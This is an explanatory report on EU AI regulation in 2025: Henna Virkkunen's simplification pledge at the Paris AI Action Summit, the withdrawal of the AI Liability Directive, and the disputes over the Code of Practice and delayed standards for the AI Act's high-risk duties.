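# Henna Virkkunen's pledge at the Paris AI Action Summit to simplify EU digital rules, and what followed

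## What Virkkunen promised in Paris in February 2025

During the AI Action Summit, an international meeting in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, Henna Virkkunen promised that the European Union would cut red tape for industry and apply its AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in a "very innovation-friendly" manner. Virkkunen is an Executive Vice-President of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and oversees how member states and companies apply them. Most of the AI Act had not yet started to apply when she spoke, so her promise about how the Commission would apply it covered nearly all of its substance.

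### The AI Act and its original timetable

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is an EU regulation, so it applies directly and identically in every member state. It came into force on 1 August 2024, and Valle (2025), in *The AI Act*, calls it the most comprehensive regulatory framework for AI to date. A company's obligations under it depend mainly on how risky the use of its AI system is, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page distinguishes four levels of risk.

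The AI Act's top risk level covers practices that the law bans outright. The original text listed eight, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The next level covers high-risk systems, which can seriously endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples include software that sorts job applicants' CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery. Providers of these systems must, among other things, manage the risks, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. Limited-risk systems carry transparency duties, so that a person talking to a chatbot knows it is a machine. Everything else, which is most AI, falls into the lowest level and has no special duties.

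General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can serve many tasks and so do not fit a scheme built on uses. The Act gives their providers separate duties. All this was to take effect in stages:

| Date | What was to start applying |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans, and a duty on organisations to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough to use it |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
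| 2 August 2026 | Most duties for high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2027 | The duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices |

The law firm Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2025) noted the start of the AI Act's first stage. That stage began eight days before the summit opened, and the Commission published its guidelines on the bans only on 4 February. At the time of the summit, a company selling CV-screening software still had almost eighteen months before the high-risk duties applied to it.

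### What she had promised before the summit

Virkkunen is a Finnish politician of the centre-right European People's Party. According to Euronews (2024), she served two terms in the European Parliament and won a third in June 2024, shortly before her government nominated her to the Commission. Euronews also reviewed her parliamentary questions and found a growing interest in small and medium-sized companies. She had earlier been a journalist and held several ministerial posts in Finland. Her portfolio, Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy, covers AI, microchips, cloud computing, telecoms networks and cybersecurity. She is also responsible for enforcing the EU's recent digital laws, several of which she had worked on as a legislator.

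Before Parliament votes on a new Commission, it sends each candidate written questions. Kroet and Armangau (2024), reporting on Virkkunen's replies on 23 October, led with her wish to make Europe the "AI continent". She also discussed red tape throughout her replies. In *Questionnaire to the Commissioner-designate*, she named five strands of action to strengthen European competitiveness. The second was "effective implementation, enforcement and simplification of rules and regulations", along with less bureaucracy.

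She had no complaint about the AI Act, though. She wrote that it followed "a targeted risk-based approach", gave the member states one clear set of rules, and left room for innovation through exceptions for research and through regulatory sandboxes, controlled settings in which companies can test systems with a regulator's support. She offered "timely and predictable implementation" and warned that there was "no time to lose" on the technical standards companies would need to comply. She did raise the possibility of simplifying two other laws, the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms deal with illegal content and other risks, and the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest platforms' market power. The first was due for review in November 2025 and the second in May 2026. She came closest to her later language in Paris when she wrote about cybersecurity, where she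 said she would enforce two new laws "in an innovation and business-friendly way".

At her confirmation hearing on 12 November 2024, Virkkunen undertook to have the AI Act "swiftly implemented as an enabler for innovation", according to the European Parliament's transcript, *Confirmation hearing of Henna Virkkunen* (2024). She told members that she would strive to reduce reporting obligations. Since many digital rules were up for review during her term, she also wanted to consider with them "where there is space for cutting red tape". In December, when she was in office, Hersey (2024) reported in *Paris AI summit should showcase EU governance approach, Virkkunen says* that she wanted the summit to promote the "European model" for handling AI.

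In January 2025, Virkkunen was still defending the Act as a light burden. Replying to a member of Parliament in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, Virkkunen (2025) wrote that the Act "limits administrative burden" on those who provide and use AI systems. She explained that its main requirements fell on a small number of high-risk systems, and that for many of those the provider could assess its own compliance. Parliament's website last updated the answer on 21 January. About three weeks later, she told a news agency that Europe's rules overlapped too much. Her emphasis had changed, though both statements can be true, since a law may impose little burden on its own and still duplicate other laws.

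On 29 January the Commission presented the Competitiveness Compass, its economic programme for the next five years. In *Statement by Executive Vice-President Séjourné on the EU Competitiveness Compass*, Séjourné summed up the new doctrine as "competitiveness", repeated three times. He made simplification his first point and called it a "shock". So when Virkkunen arrived in Paris less than two weeks later, simplification was already a general policy agreed at the top of the Commission. She publicly directed it, in agreement with industry, at the digital rules she was responsible for.

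### Her remarks, by date and occasion

The European Commission announced in *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen participates in AI Action Summit* (2025) that she would update a panel on Monday 10 February on the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code is a voluntary document on how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. More than 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society were then helping to draft it. One part would cover transparency and copyright for all such models on the European market, and another would set out how to assess and reduce risks from the most advanced models, which might cause large-scale harm. The Commission also assured companies that "the Code does not add any new obligations". This was the Commission's statement before the event, not a quotation from Virkkunen on the panel.

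The same day, she was due at a workshop on AI Factories, the Commission's scheme to give start-ups and researchers access to public supercomputers. The European Commission (2025), in a separate announcement about its delegation to the summit, also lists her at the Élysée Palace, where President Emmanuel Macron was bringing European leaders together with chief executives. She may have heard the companies' case most directly at that meeting. Mügge and Saari (2025) write in *The EU AI Policy Pivot* that technology executives and European heads of state at the summit discussed how "to create a drastically simplified AI regulatory framework", which went well beyond what anyone in the Commission was offering in public.

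Virkkunen's best-documented words come from a Reuters interview, carried by Gulf Times. She said she agreed with industries that "we also have to look at our rules", because "we have too much overlapping regulation", and pledged, "We will cut red tape and the administrative burden from our industries." According to the report, she also promised that the EU would implement its rules in a business-friendly way and admitted that she had "gotten the message", but both of these are the reporter's phrasing. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* article attributes the business-friendly promise to her and Macron jointly, again without quotation marks, and prints the same interview quotations.

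The assurance about the AI Act is less well documented. Bortoletto (2025), in *Von der Leyen’s “European way” to artificial intelligence*, a report of 11 February for the Italian news site Eunews, quotes Virkkunen as saying that the EU would implement the Act in a "very innovation-friendly" manner, but does not name the occasion. The English text is a translation, and its other quotations from her look like the Reuters ones translated into Italian and back, such as her promise to "reduce red tape and administrative burdens on our industries". "Very innovation-friendly" is probably close to what she said, because it resembles her phrase about cybersecurity in October, but the exact wording is less certain than that of the interview. Bortoletto also reports, as the Commission's plan rather than as Virkkunen's words, that the Commission meant to reach its goal through several omnibuses, bills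 that each amend several existing laws. One was to come in late February and two more in the second half of 2025.

Silicon UK's *France, EU Promise Simplified Regulation For AI Growth* quotes a more guarded remark, again without identifying the occasion. Virkkunen said she wanted to "find the balance" between encouraging innovation and "mitigating the most serious risks". This got little attention compared with her line on red tape, although it is the only one of her quoted remarks from those two days that mentions the AI Act's purpose.

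On Tuesday 11 February she spoke at Station F, a large start-up incubator in Paris. The Commission had announced beforehand that she would speak about Europe's strengths in trustworthy AI, such as its talent and supercomputers. The European Commission (2025) lists in its audiovisual archive a recording of her closing speech at the summit's "Business Day", which lasts 10 minutes and 51 seconds. Business France's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* page places that event at Station F on the same date, so this is almost certainly the same speech. It is her longest listed statement from the two days and the least known. The archive entry has no transcript, and the press reports of the summit quote remarks she made elsewhere.

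She returned to the theme after the summit, in an interview with the *Financial Times* that week. *Europe relaxes AI regulation in bid to keep up with US* (2025), a Telecoms.com article of 14 February, reports her saying in the interview that the EU wanted to "help and support" companies when applying AI rules, and had to ensure "that we are not creating more reporting obligations for our companies". Telecoms.com relates "help and support" to the AI rules in general, while Mügge and Saari relate it specifically to the Code of Practice and add that she contrasted it with restricting companies. Her promise not to create more obligations is milder than her promise to cut existing ones, and she made both within a few days.

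### The other speeches, and the pressure from Washington

Others at the summit also promised simpler rules. On the Monday, Macron told the summit, "We will simplify", and said Europe had to "resynchronise with the rest of the world". His model was Notre-Dame cathedral, which builders restored within about five years of the 2019 fire under special, simplified rules. He wanted the same approach for data centres and for bringing AI products to market. He also announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. In the later version of the Reuters report, China Daily's *France, EU promise to cut red tape on AI* (2025), Macron said a forthcoming Commission strategy would be a chance "to simplify our regulations".

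Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, spoke the same day. In *The AI Action Summit*, Pichai (2025) called AI "a once in a lifetime technology", and Computer Weekly quotes his warning that it cannot flourish in "a fragmented regulatory environment", with different rules in different countries and regions. Within the EU, the AI Act is supposed to fix that problem. Virkkunen took up a different complaint, that several EU laws impose similar requirements on the same company at once. The AI Act can make this overlap worse because it adds a new law on top of older ones.

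Commission president Ursula von der Leyen (2025), in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, defended the Act on the Tuesday. She said its purpose was to give 450 million people a single set of safety rules "instead of 27 different national regulations", and that safety was in the interest of business. She conceded only afterwards that things had to become easier for companies: "we have to cut red tape. And we will." Most of the speech dealt with Europe's place in the AI race, its own approach to the technology and its computing infrastructure, and near the end she announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI investment. Birchard (2025), in *How EU wants to change AI, big tech image amid US pressure*, remarked that she said the words "rules" and "regulations" only once. The line on red tape was also quoted without its context in the headline of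 Adamson and Madhani (2025), *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*, where a reader would attribute it to the American vice-president.

JD Vance's speech, also on the Tuesday, was harsher. He said excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and asked "our European friends in particular" to look at AI "with optimism rather than trepidation". Duball notes in *Deregulation, competition take center stage at AI Action Summit* that Vance singled out the Digital Services Act and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, but never mentioned the AI Act. He warned that the United States "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. Some sixty participants signed the summit's closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

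Virkkunen's interview was in print before Vance spoke, so her pledge could not have been a reply to his speech. The Reuters report in Gulf Times describes Monday's speeches as "yesterday" and says that Vance *could* set out the American position "today". Wider pressure from Washington is harder to rule out. President Donald Trump had revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety on 20 January, and the Reuters report ties the calls for a lighter touch to his policies. But Virkkunen had already promised simplification in her October answers, about two weeks before Trump won the election. Mügge and Saari, writing on 25 February, saw her "doing the rounds in the press" to dispel the impression of retreat under American coercion, but they also thought that the appetite for new rules in Brussels had been fading for years. Most likely, the Commission already wanted to simplify, and American pressure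 made the AI rules a more urgent place to start, though the published record is not enough to determine how much each mattered.

Some people at the summit did not welcome the turn. Brian Chen, policy director at Data & Society, a US non-profit research group, told Reuters that he worried about "pressures from the US and elsewhere to weaken the EU's AI Act" and its existing protections. Carla Hustedt, who directs the Centre for Digital Society at Germany's Mercator Foundation, told Birchard that the talk against regulation could lead to "us not taking implementation seriously", just as good laws were ready for enforcement. Virkkunen's words gave some grounds for both concerns.

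### What the pledge left open

In her published remarks from Paris, Virkkunen did not name any article of the AI Act that she wanted to amend or any date in its timetable that she wanted to move. She also did not say which laws overlapped. She might have been more specific only in her Station F speech, but a concrete proposal to reopen the Act, made to an audience of start-ups and investors, would have been news, and nobody reported one.

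Her promise can be understood in two ways. "Innovation-friendly" implementation needs no new law. The Commission can write generous guidelines, keep the Code of Practice short, press for usable standards and encourage sandboxes, all within the text that Parliament and the member states adopted in 2024. Mügge and Saari suspected that something similar was already under way, a search for "flexibility" that would weaken the law "without changing its letter". If two laws each require a company to file a report, however, guidance can align the forms, but usually only an amendment, which needs the consent of both Parliament and the member states, can remove one of the duties. Her words on overlap therefore implied changing the law, whether or not she intended it, although her words on the AI Act implied only applying it leniently.

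Duball judged at the time that a full reassessment of EU rules was "not yet on the table", and nothing Virkkunen said contradicts that. In November the Commission would propose postponing the high-risk duties, but none of her quoted remarks mentions a delay. The first concrete step came on the day of her Station F speech, when the Commission adopted a work programme that dropped a separate proposal, a directive on liability for harm involving AI, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

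## The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022 as a companion to the AI Act, which aims to prevent harm but does not compensate people harmed by AI systems. They have to sue, usually under national law, and the directive would have made those lawsuits easier to win. It would not have set new standards for how companies build or run AI. It had also never become law, so withdrawing it did not relieve companies of any reporting duty.

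### How the directive would have worked

A person who sues over harm outside a contract must usually prove that the defendant was at fault, that she suffered damage, and that the fault caused the damage. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) explains that AI makes this hard because the system stands between the defendant's conduct and the harm, and an outsider may be unable to trace how one led to the other. The proposal kept national definitions of fault and damage and changed only how a claimant could prove her case.

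Article 3 would have let a court order the provider of a high-risk AI system, or the organisation using it, to disclose relevant evidence. The AI Act requires companies to keep records on these systems but gives an injured person no right to see them. Someone who had not yet sued could also have requested an order, if the company had already refused to give her the evidence. She would have needed enough facts to make her claim plausible, and the court would have had to keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. If a company she was suing disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty.

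Article 4 was about causation. A court would presume that the defendant's fault had led the AI system to produce its output, or to fail to produce one, if three conditions held:

1. The claimant had proved a breach of a duty meant to prevent that kind of harm, or the court had presumed one because the defendant withheld evidence.
2. The breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output.
3. The claimant had proved that the output caused her damage.

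The presumption would have applied to the provider of a high-risk system only if the provider had breached certain AI Act requirements, such as those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Failing to file a document with an authority would not have been enough. For other systems, the presumption would have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. The defendant could always have rebutted it, for instance by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage.

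Suppose a woman applies for a job online and is rejected by CV-screening software, a high-risk system under the AI Act. She suspects that it marks down applicants with career breaks, who are mostly women. Under the directive, she could have asked the software's maker for its records on the training data. If it refused, she could have gone to court with whatever evidence she had, perhaps that men with similar CVs got interviews. If the court ordered disclosure and the records showed that the data fell short of the AI Act's quality criteria, that would establish fault. Because skewed data can easily produce skewed scores, the court would then presume that the fault led to her rejection. She would still have to show that the rejection caused her a loss for which her national law allows compensation. The maker could reply that the software rejected her for another reason, such as a missing licence.

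Without the directive, her chances depend more on where she lives. *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (Nannini, 2025) reports that Italy, Belgium, Austria and Lithuania noted during the negotiations that they had no comparable procedure for obtaining evidence early. In such a country she might never see the records, and even with them she might have to prove how the flaw affected her score. But Peter Craddock, a lawyer at Keller and Heckman, told the IAPP that victims of AI discrimination can sue under national law, and that differences between countries do not usually change the outcome much.

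The directive also would not have applied if a recruiter had looked at the software's score and then rejected the applicant herself, because the Commission reasoned that such harm could be traced to a human decision. Cristina Frattone, in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), objects that people often follow a system's recommendation without examining it properly. She thinks courts could have narrowed this exception by drawing on an earlier EU ruling about credit scores. Hiring software often only ranks candidates for a recruiter, so the directive's coverage of hiring decisions would have depended heavily on whether courts narrowed the exception.

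### What the Product Liability Directive covers

The EU did adopt the other half of the 2022 liability package. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not at fault, and expressly counts software as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, while the old rules still cover earlier ones.

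Under the revised law, a court must presume that a product is defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A patient injured by faulty diagnostic software therefore gets much of the help that the AI Liability Directive would have offered, without having to prove fault. In cases like this, critics were right that the two laws would have overlapped.

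But the law covers only death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless its owner uses it exclusively for work; and the loss of data not used professionally. It leaves out discrimination, invasions of privacy, damage to reputation and purely financial losses, and only individuals can claim, not companies. The rejected job applicant would have no case unless, for example, the rejection had caused her a recognised psychological illness. For everything else she would depend on national law, where the AI Liability Directive would have helped her.

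### From the work programme to the Official Journal

Parliament suspended its discussions on the directive until the EU had adopted the AI Act, according to the European Parliament's history of the proposal, *AI liability directive*. In July 2024, seven months before it gave up on the proposal, the Commission sent legislators a new version that matched the final Act. This version also increased the responsibility of companies that deploy AI, according to Sasdelli's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. On 21 January 2025 Axel Voss, the German centre-right member steering the directive through Parliament, invited public comments and published a calendar that ran into 2026.

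The Commission adopted its 2025 work programme on 11 February and published it that evening, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes to withdraw its proposal for an AI Liability Directive*. Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner for relations with the other EU institutions, presented it to Parliament on 12 February. It listed the directive among the proposals that the Commission intended to withdraw within six months. The Commission gave "no foreseeable agreement" as the reason and said it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach. That reason is not very informative, because the entry for a regulation on patents has the same wording in the programme's annexes, the European Commission's *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025). Some other entries give more specific reasons, such as that talks on a VAT proposal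 had stopped in 2019.

The Commission seems to have added the directive to the list very late. LexisNexis' *EU to withdraw AI Liability Directive unless Parliament and Council commit* (2025) reports that this happened "at the eleventh hour", after pressure from Virkkunen. According to Nannini, Michael McGrath, the commissioner formally responsible for the directive, was publicly defending it on the day his colleagues decided to withdraw it. Neither account describes what Virkkunen said to her colleagues.

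On 12 February, Šefčovič said the Commission would keep the directive if legislators made clear that they still wanted to work on it, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *We'll keep AI Liability Directive alive if legislators ask, EU Commission says*. Bertuzzi thought the Council, where national governments negotiate, was unlikely to ask. Parliament could take the Commission to court, but an earlier judgment had upheld the Commission's power to withdraw a proposal if it gives adequate reasons. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025. It became official on 6 October 2025, when the Official Journal published the European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025). The directive was one of 32 proposals withdrawn that day, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission officially withdraws 32 legislative proposals* (2025).

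### Why the Commission dropped it

Some observers suspected American pressure because of the timing. Digital Watch's *EU denies US influence over AI regulation rollback* places the work programme one day after Vance's speech in Paris, but the Commission published it on the same evening. The coincidence is therefore more striking, but the speech is a less likely cause because the Commission would have had only hours to react. Pressure from the Trump administration over the preceding weeks is a more plausible influence. Virkkunen denied it in her *Financial Times* interview, which *Europe relaxes AI regulation in bid to keep up* reported on 14 February, saying that the push to deregulate was not "dependent on the US" and came from the EU's own wish to be more competitive. Her denial is weak evidence because, as Mügge and Saari point out, the EU would have lost credibility by admitting to American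 pressure. The serious opposition that the directive already faced in Europe is a better reason to doubt that American pressure led to its withdrawal.

Voss told the IAPP that the reason for the withdrawal "likely lies in pressure from industry lobbyists" who saw any liability rules as a threat to their business. In a LinkedIn post quoted by Sifted, he accused the Commission of choosing "a Wild West approach to AI liability that benefits only Big Tech". The post disappeared within a day, and Nannini guesses that Voss's party pressured him. The industry had a motive, and the lobby group CCIA Europe welcomed the withdrawal, but Voss was inferring the lobbyists' influence and named no meeting or document in the statements quoted. Businesses had also not always been united against new liability rules. In the Commission's consultation before the 2022 proposal, most companies opposed liability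 without fault, but easing the burden of proof had more support, particularly among small firms.

The Commission officially said that the proposal was stuck, and there is good evidence for that. Sasdelli describes diplomats as indifferent from the start. By October 2024 some governments were openly hostile. France saw no justification for the proposal and feared it could backfire, according to Nannini. The Austrian, Belgian and Czech governments also had doubts, and even more sympathetic governments, such as the Dutch and the Swedish, found the text too complex. In Parliament, Kosma Złotowski, who was drafting the internal market committee's opinion, called the directive "premature and unnecessary" in January 2025, before the Paris summit. On 18 February Ioana Mazilescu, an official in the Commission's justice department, told that committee that the withdrawal was mainly due to difficulties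 with the proposal. But according to Newswav's *EU Commission to decide whether to scrap AI liability rules by August*, a Commission official told the committee that day that the Commission would wait for the views of Parliament and the member states and then "carefully think about the withdrawal".

In May the internal market committee called on the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting the directive, according to Parliament's history of the file. Nannini reports that the internal market committee voted to continue work on it, but Parliament's record is the better authority.

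Still, "no foreseeable agreement" was a forecast, since neither Parliament nor the Council had yet voted on a position. Much of the delay came from the decision to finish the AI Act first, and Poland, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2025, had expressed interest in continuing. The opposition makes the forecast reasonable, but Virkkunen's campaign for simpler rules explains the late decision in February, since the opposition had existed for months. The new work programme was full of simplification measures, and a proposal that few governments supported was easy to give up. If LexisNexis is right about her role, the withdrawal was the first concrete result of the policy she promoted in Paris. Lobbying and American pressure may have strengthened that policy, but the evidence that either decided the directive's fate is circumstantial.

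### Virkkunen's defence and the case for a regulation

On 9 April 2025, members of Parliament's legal affairs committee asked Virkkunen to explain the withdrawal. She answered that the directive would not have created uniform rules, because "member states implement the rules in different ways", Kroet reports in *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*. She preferred regulations, which apply identically across the EU. She also said the EU should fully implement the AI Act and simplify its existing digital rules before proposing anything new. Agence Europe headlined its coverage *Henna Virkkunen evasive in response to criticism*.

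Voss replied that the EU needed liability rules to create a true single market, regardless of the trend toward simplification. Sergey Lagodinsky of the Greens said he was "very puzzled" by the reasons for the withdrawal. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, sided with Virkkunen, arguing that product liability law and national law already gave consumers enough ways to claim compensation. Two days earlier, Voss and the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei had written to the Commission to object that negotiators had removed safeguards from the AI Act on the promise that the liability directive would provide them.

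Virkkunen's point about directives is correct, but it supports replacing the proposal with a regulation rather than leaving the matter to national law. A study for Parliament had recommended a regulation on software liability in September 2024. *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU's AI strategy* (2025), published by the think tank CEPS six weeks before her appearance, also called for a regulation. It argued that an AI company in Europe faces 27 national liability regimes and 27 sets of court procedures, which only a few very large American and Chinese companies can easily afford. CEPS wanted the regulation to also cover discrimination and other harms outside product liability law, and to let victims pursue the developers of underlying models as well as the companies using them.

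Nannini likewise argues that dropping the directive burdens small European companies, because they must learn a different set of rules in each country. The reasoning is sound, but his figures do not measure this problem. For example, he cites research finding that the GDPR cut EU companies' profits by 8.1% on average. The GDPR is an EU regulation, so that figure reflects the cost of complying with a common law more than the cost of having 27 different ones. The withdrawn directive would also have left most of the differences in place, because it would have harmonised only rules of proof and let member states keep rules more favourable to victims. Companies would still have needed advice on each country's law, which is why Verfassungsblog's analysis concludes that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses.

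A regulation could remove more of those differences, but it would be harder to pass. The Commission had chosen a directive in 2022 partly because member states guard their traditions in private law and could fit a directive into their own systems. Several governments found even that unnecessary or too complicated, and a regulation on liability would have required more of them. Virkkunen's preference for regulations therefore did not offer a way to overcome the lack of agreement that the Commission had given as its reason for the withdrawal. Taken literally, her argument for waiting ruled out a new liability proposal of either type until the whole AI Act applied, which was due in August 2027 under the timetable then in force.

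## From the pledge to a proposal to delay the AI Act, March to November 2025

Over nine months the Commission went from promising to make the AI Act easier to apply to asking Parliament and the Council to amend it. Virkkunen did not publicly call for a delay in the spring, refused to rule one out in June, opposed one in September, and in November backed a bill that could postpone the high-risk duties by up to 16 months. From June onwards she linked a delay to whether companies would have the technical standards they needed in time.

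### The fitness check and the AI Continent Action Plan

On 25 March 2025 Virkkunen told a *Financial Times* conference in Brussels that the Commission would carry out a digital fitness check, a review of all its digital laws together to find overlaps and unnecessary burdens. Kroet quotes her in *EU Commissioner touts April launch of AI plan to boost deployment* as saying that "it is often the same small and medium" sized companies that must comply with the different rules. She had made the same complaint in Paris, and the fitness check gave the Commission a procedure for addressing it. The procedure was slow, and the Commission opened its public consultation only in November.

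The European Commission published its *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) on 9 April. Most of it concerned computing power, data and skills, and the chapter on the AI Act mainly offered help. A service desk in the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees the Act, would answer companies' questions, and the Commission would consult them on where the rules caused trouble. It promised to have implementing measures ready before each part of the Act applied. It also wrote that the EU should "first gain experience" with the rules before considering new AI legislation. But the chapter's list of actions mentioned "possible simplification of the AI Act", so the Commission was already keeping open the option of amending it.

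According to CADE's *Virkkunen's AI Act simplification initiative*, Virkkunen was more direct when she presented the plan, saying she was committed to the Act's principles but was looking for reporting duties to cut. She told Parliament's legal affairs committee that the consultation was "feeding now our simplification proposal". Frederico Oliveira da Silva of the consumer organisation BEUC objected that the EU's credibility with consumers was at stake and that the Commission should concentrate on applying the law before revising it. Virkkunen answered such criticism by saying she did not see cuts to reporting "harming anyone". That depends on which reports she meant, and she did not specify. Authorities may learn of a malfunction in a high-risk system only because its provider has to report it.

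### The dispute over the Code of Practice

On the day Virkkunen announced the fitness check, current and former members of Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act sent her a letter about the third draft of the Code of Practice. Fortune published the letter in full. It concerned the most powerful general-purpose models, whose providers must test for and reduce "systemic risks". Under the Act, these risks include large-scale harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

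Independent experts were drafting the Code for the AI Office. Their first draft required providers to treat large-scale disinformation and discrimination as systemic risks. The second no longer named disinformation but still covered discrimination, election interference and other mass manipulation. The third moved risks to democracy and to rights such as non-discrimination to a list "for potential consideration", and providers could choose whether to assess them. The letter called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow an adopted law in this way, and said that the negotiators had never intended these assessments to be voluntary.

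The negotiators' memory of their intentions is useful evidence, but the Act's definition supports them better. A voluntary code can describe how to carry out a duty but cannot reduce it. The draft also fits the search for "flexibility" that Mügge and Saari had suspected in February. Brando Benifei, the letter's first signatory, saw American pressure behind the change and thought concessions to the Trump administration "would never be enough". But he had met the AI Office's experts that day and came away hopeful that they would reverse it. The Commission told Fortune that it would answer the letter in due course and reserved its position until the final draft.

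In May Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, and the venture investor Sten Tamkivi disputed the idea that AI rules were the red tape to cut. In *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards* (Uuk and Tamkivi, 2025), they compared starting a company in Estonia, which takes ten minutes online and costs about €200, with starting one in Belgium, where notary fees alone exceed €1,000 and the process can take weeks. A start-up meets such obstacles again whenever it expands into another member state. By contrast, Uuk and Tamkivi counted about ten companies in the world that build the most capable models, all rich enough to pay for independent safety tests.

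This is a good argument against weakening the Code's safety chapter. It is less convincing when applied to the high-risk duties, which the Commission eventually proposed to delay, because even a ten-person start-up that sells CV-screening software has to meet them.

### Why the missing standards mattered

Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, a provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The Act states these requirements, which range from risk management to cybersecurity, in general terms. For example, the maker of CV-screening software must use sufficiently representative training data, but the Act contains no test for what is sufficient.

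Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, should fill in this detail. Once the Commission has reviewed a standard and listed it in the Official Journal, the system of a company that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority would have to show that the system does not comply.

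Following a standard is voluntary, and under the 2024 text the duties would have taken effect on schedule even if no standard existed. The CV-screening company would have had to devise its own test of representativeness, document it, and defend it if an authority disagreed. It could have assessed its own product, because Article 43 of the Act, reproduced by SpringLex (2024), prescribes internal control for most of the listed high-risk uses. But makers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may choose self-assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission, according to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 43*. If neither exists, they need an outside assessor, and member states were also late in designating those.

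If standards are late, the AI Act allows the European Commission to adopt "common specifications" instead. Under Article 41, a company that follows these specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows the standards. In November 2025, the Commission had no common specifications ready either.

The standards had fallen far behind schedule. The Commission requested them in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two of the official European standards bodies. The original deadline was April 2025, according to the bodies' presentation to national governments, *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025). *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) gives August 2025, but the presentation is the more direct source. In April 2025 the bodies told Kroet that the work would run into 2026. The Commission then set a new deadline of August 2026, when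 most high-risk duties were due to start. By September 2025 the bodies projected the first deliveries for the third or fourth quarter of 2026, and the Commission would still have to review each standard before listing it.

In their presentation, the bodies blamed the technical difficulty of the standards, which were the first of their kind, the time needed to reach consensus, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. Adam Leon Smith, chair of the AIQI Consortium, also describes heated disputes within the committee over working methods and who could take part.

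In October CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have the key standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of experts who would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in public consultation, the bodies would skip the final vote and address the comments in the next version. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. At that point the first draft, on quality management, was about to go out for consultation.

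### The campaign to stop the clock

Poland, as chair of the Council, raised the idea of delay with telecoms ministers in Luxembourg on 6 June. Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts* reports that the Polish state secretary, Dariusz Standerski, promoted a "stop-the-clock" mechanism, which would postpone duties without removing them. The Czech deputy minister wanted two more years for everything not yet in force. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was open to longer deadlines because the standards were late, according to heise online's *AI Regulation*. Spain's minister, Óscar López, supported simplification but warned against deregulation.

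Virkkunen told the ministers that "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act" if the supporting standards and guidelines came too late. Andrews, in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*, also quotes her complaint that the discussion had "already created much uncertainty" and made companies less willing to engage with the process. Her complaint was fair, but she prolonged the uncertainty by keeping a delay possible. Kai Zenner, chief of staff to the MEP Axel Voss, told Andrews that the Commission was "heavily divided" and that its officials were contradicting one another, and events the following month supported his account.

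In early July, the heads of over 40 European companies, including Siemens, Philips, ASML and Mistral AI, called for a two-year pause. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Virkkunen told Politico that week that the Commission would decide by the end of August whether to delay the high-risk rules, depending on the standards. But on 4 July, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that there would be no stop-the-clock, no grace period and no pause. He said the deadlines were in the law and the Commission had to enforce it (European Commission, *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025*, 2025).

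A journalist then asked about the Politico interview, in which Virkkunen had apparently said that the standards would be ready the next month and that companies should have a year to comply once they were finished. Nobody expected the standards before the summer of 2026. Regnier replied that they "will be ready when they will be ready".

Regnier's denial left open the possibility of a delay by amendment. The Commission cannot suspend a law by announcement, but only it can propose an amendment, and in the same answer Regnier mentioned a simplification omnibus due later that year. He also said that the Commission could discuss when signatories would have to start following the Code of Practice. The Commission published the finished Code on 10 July, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August as planned.

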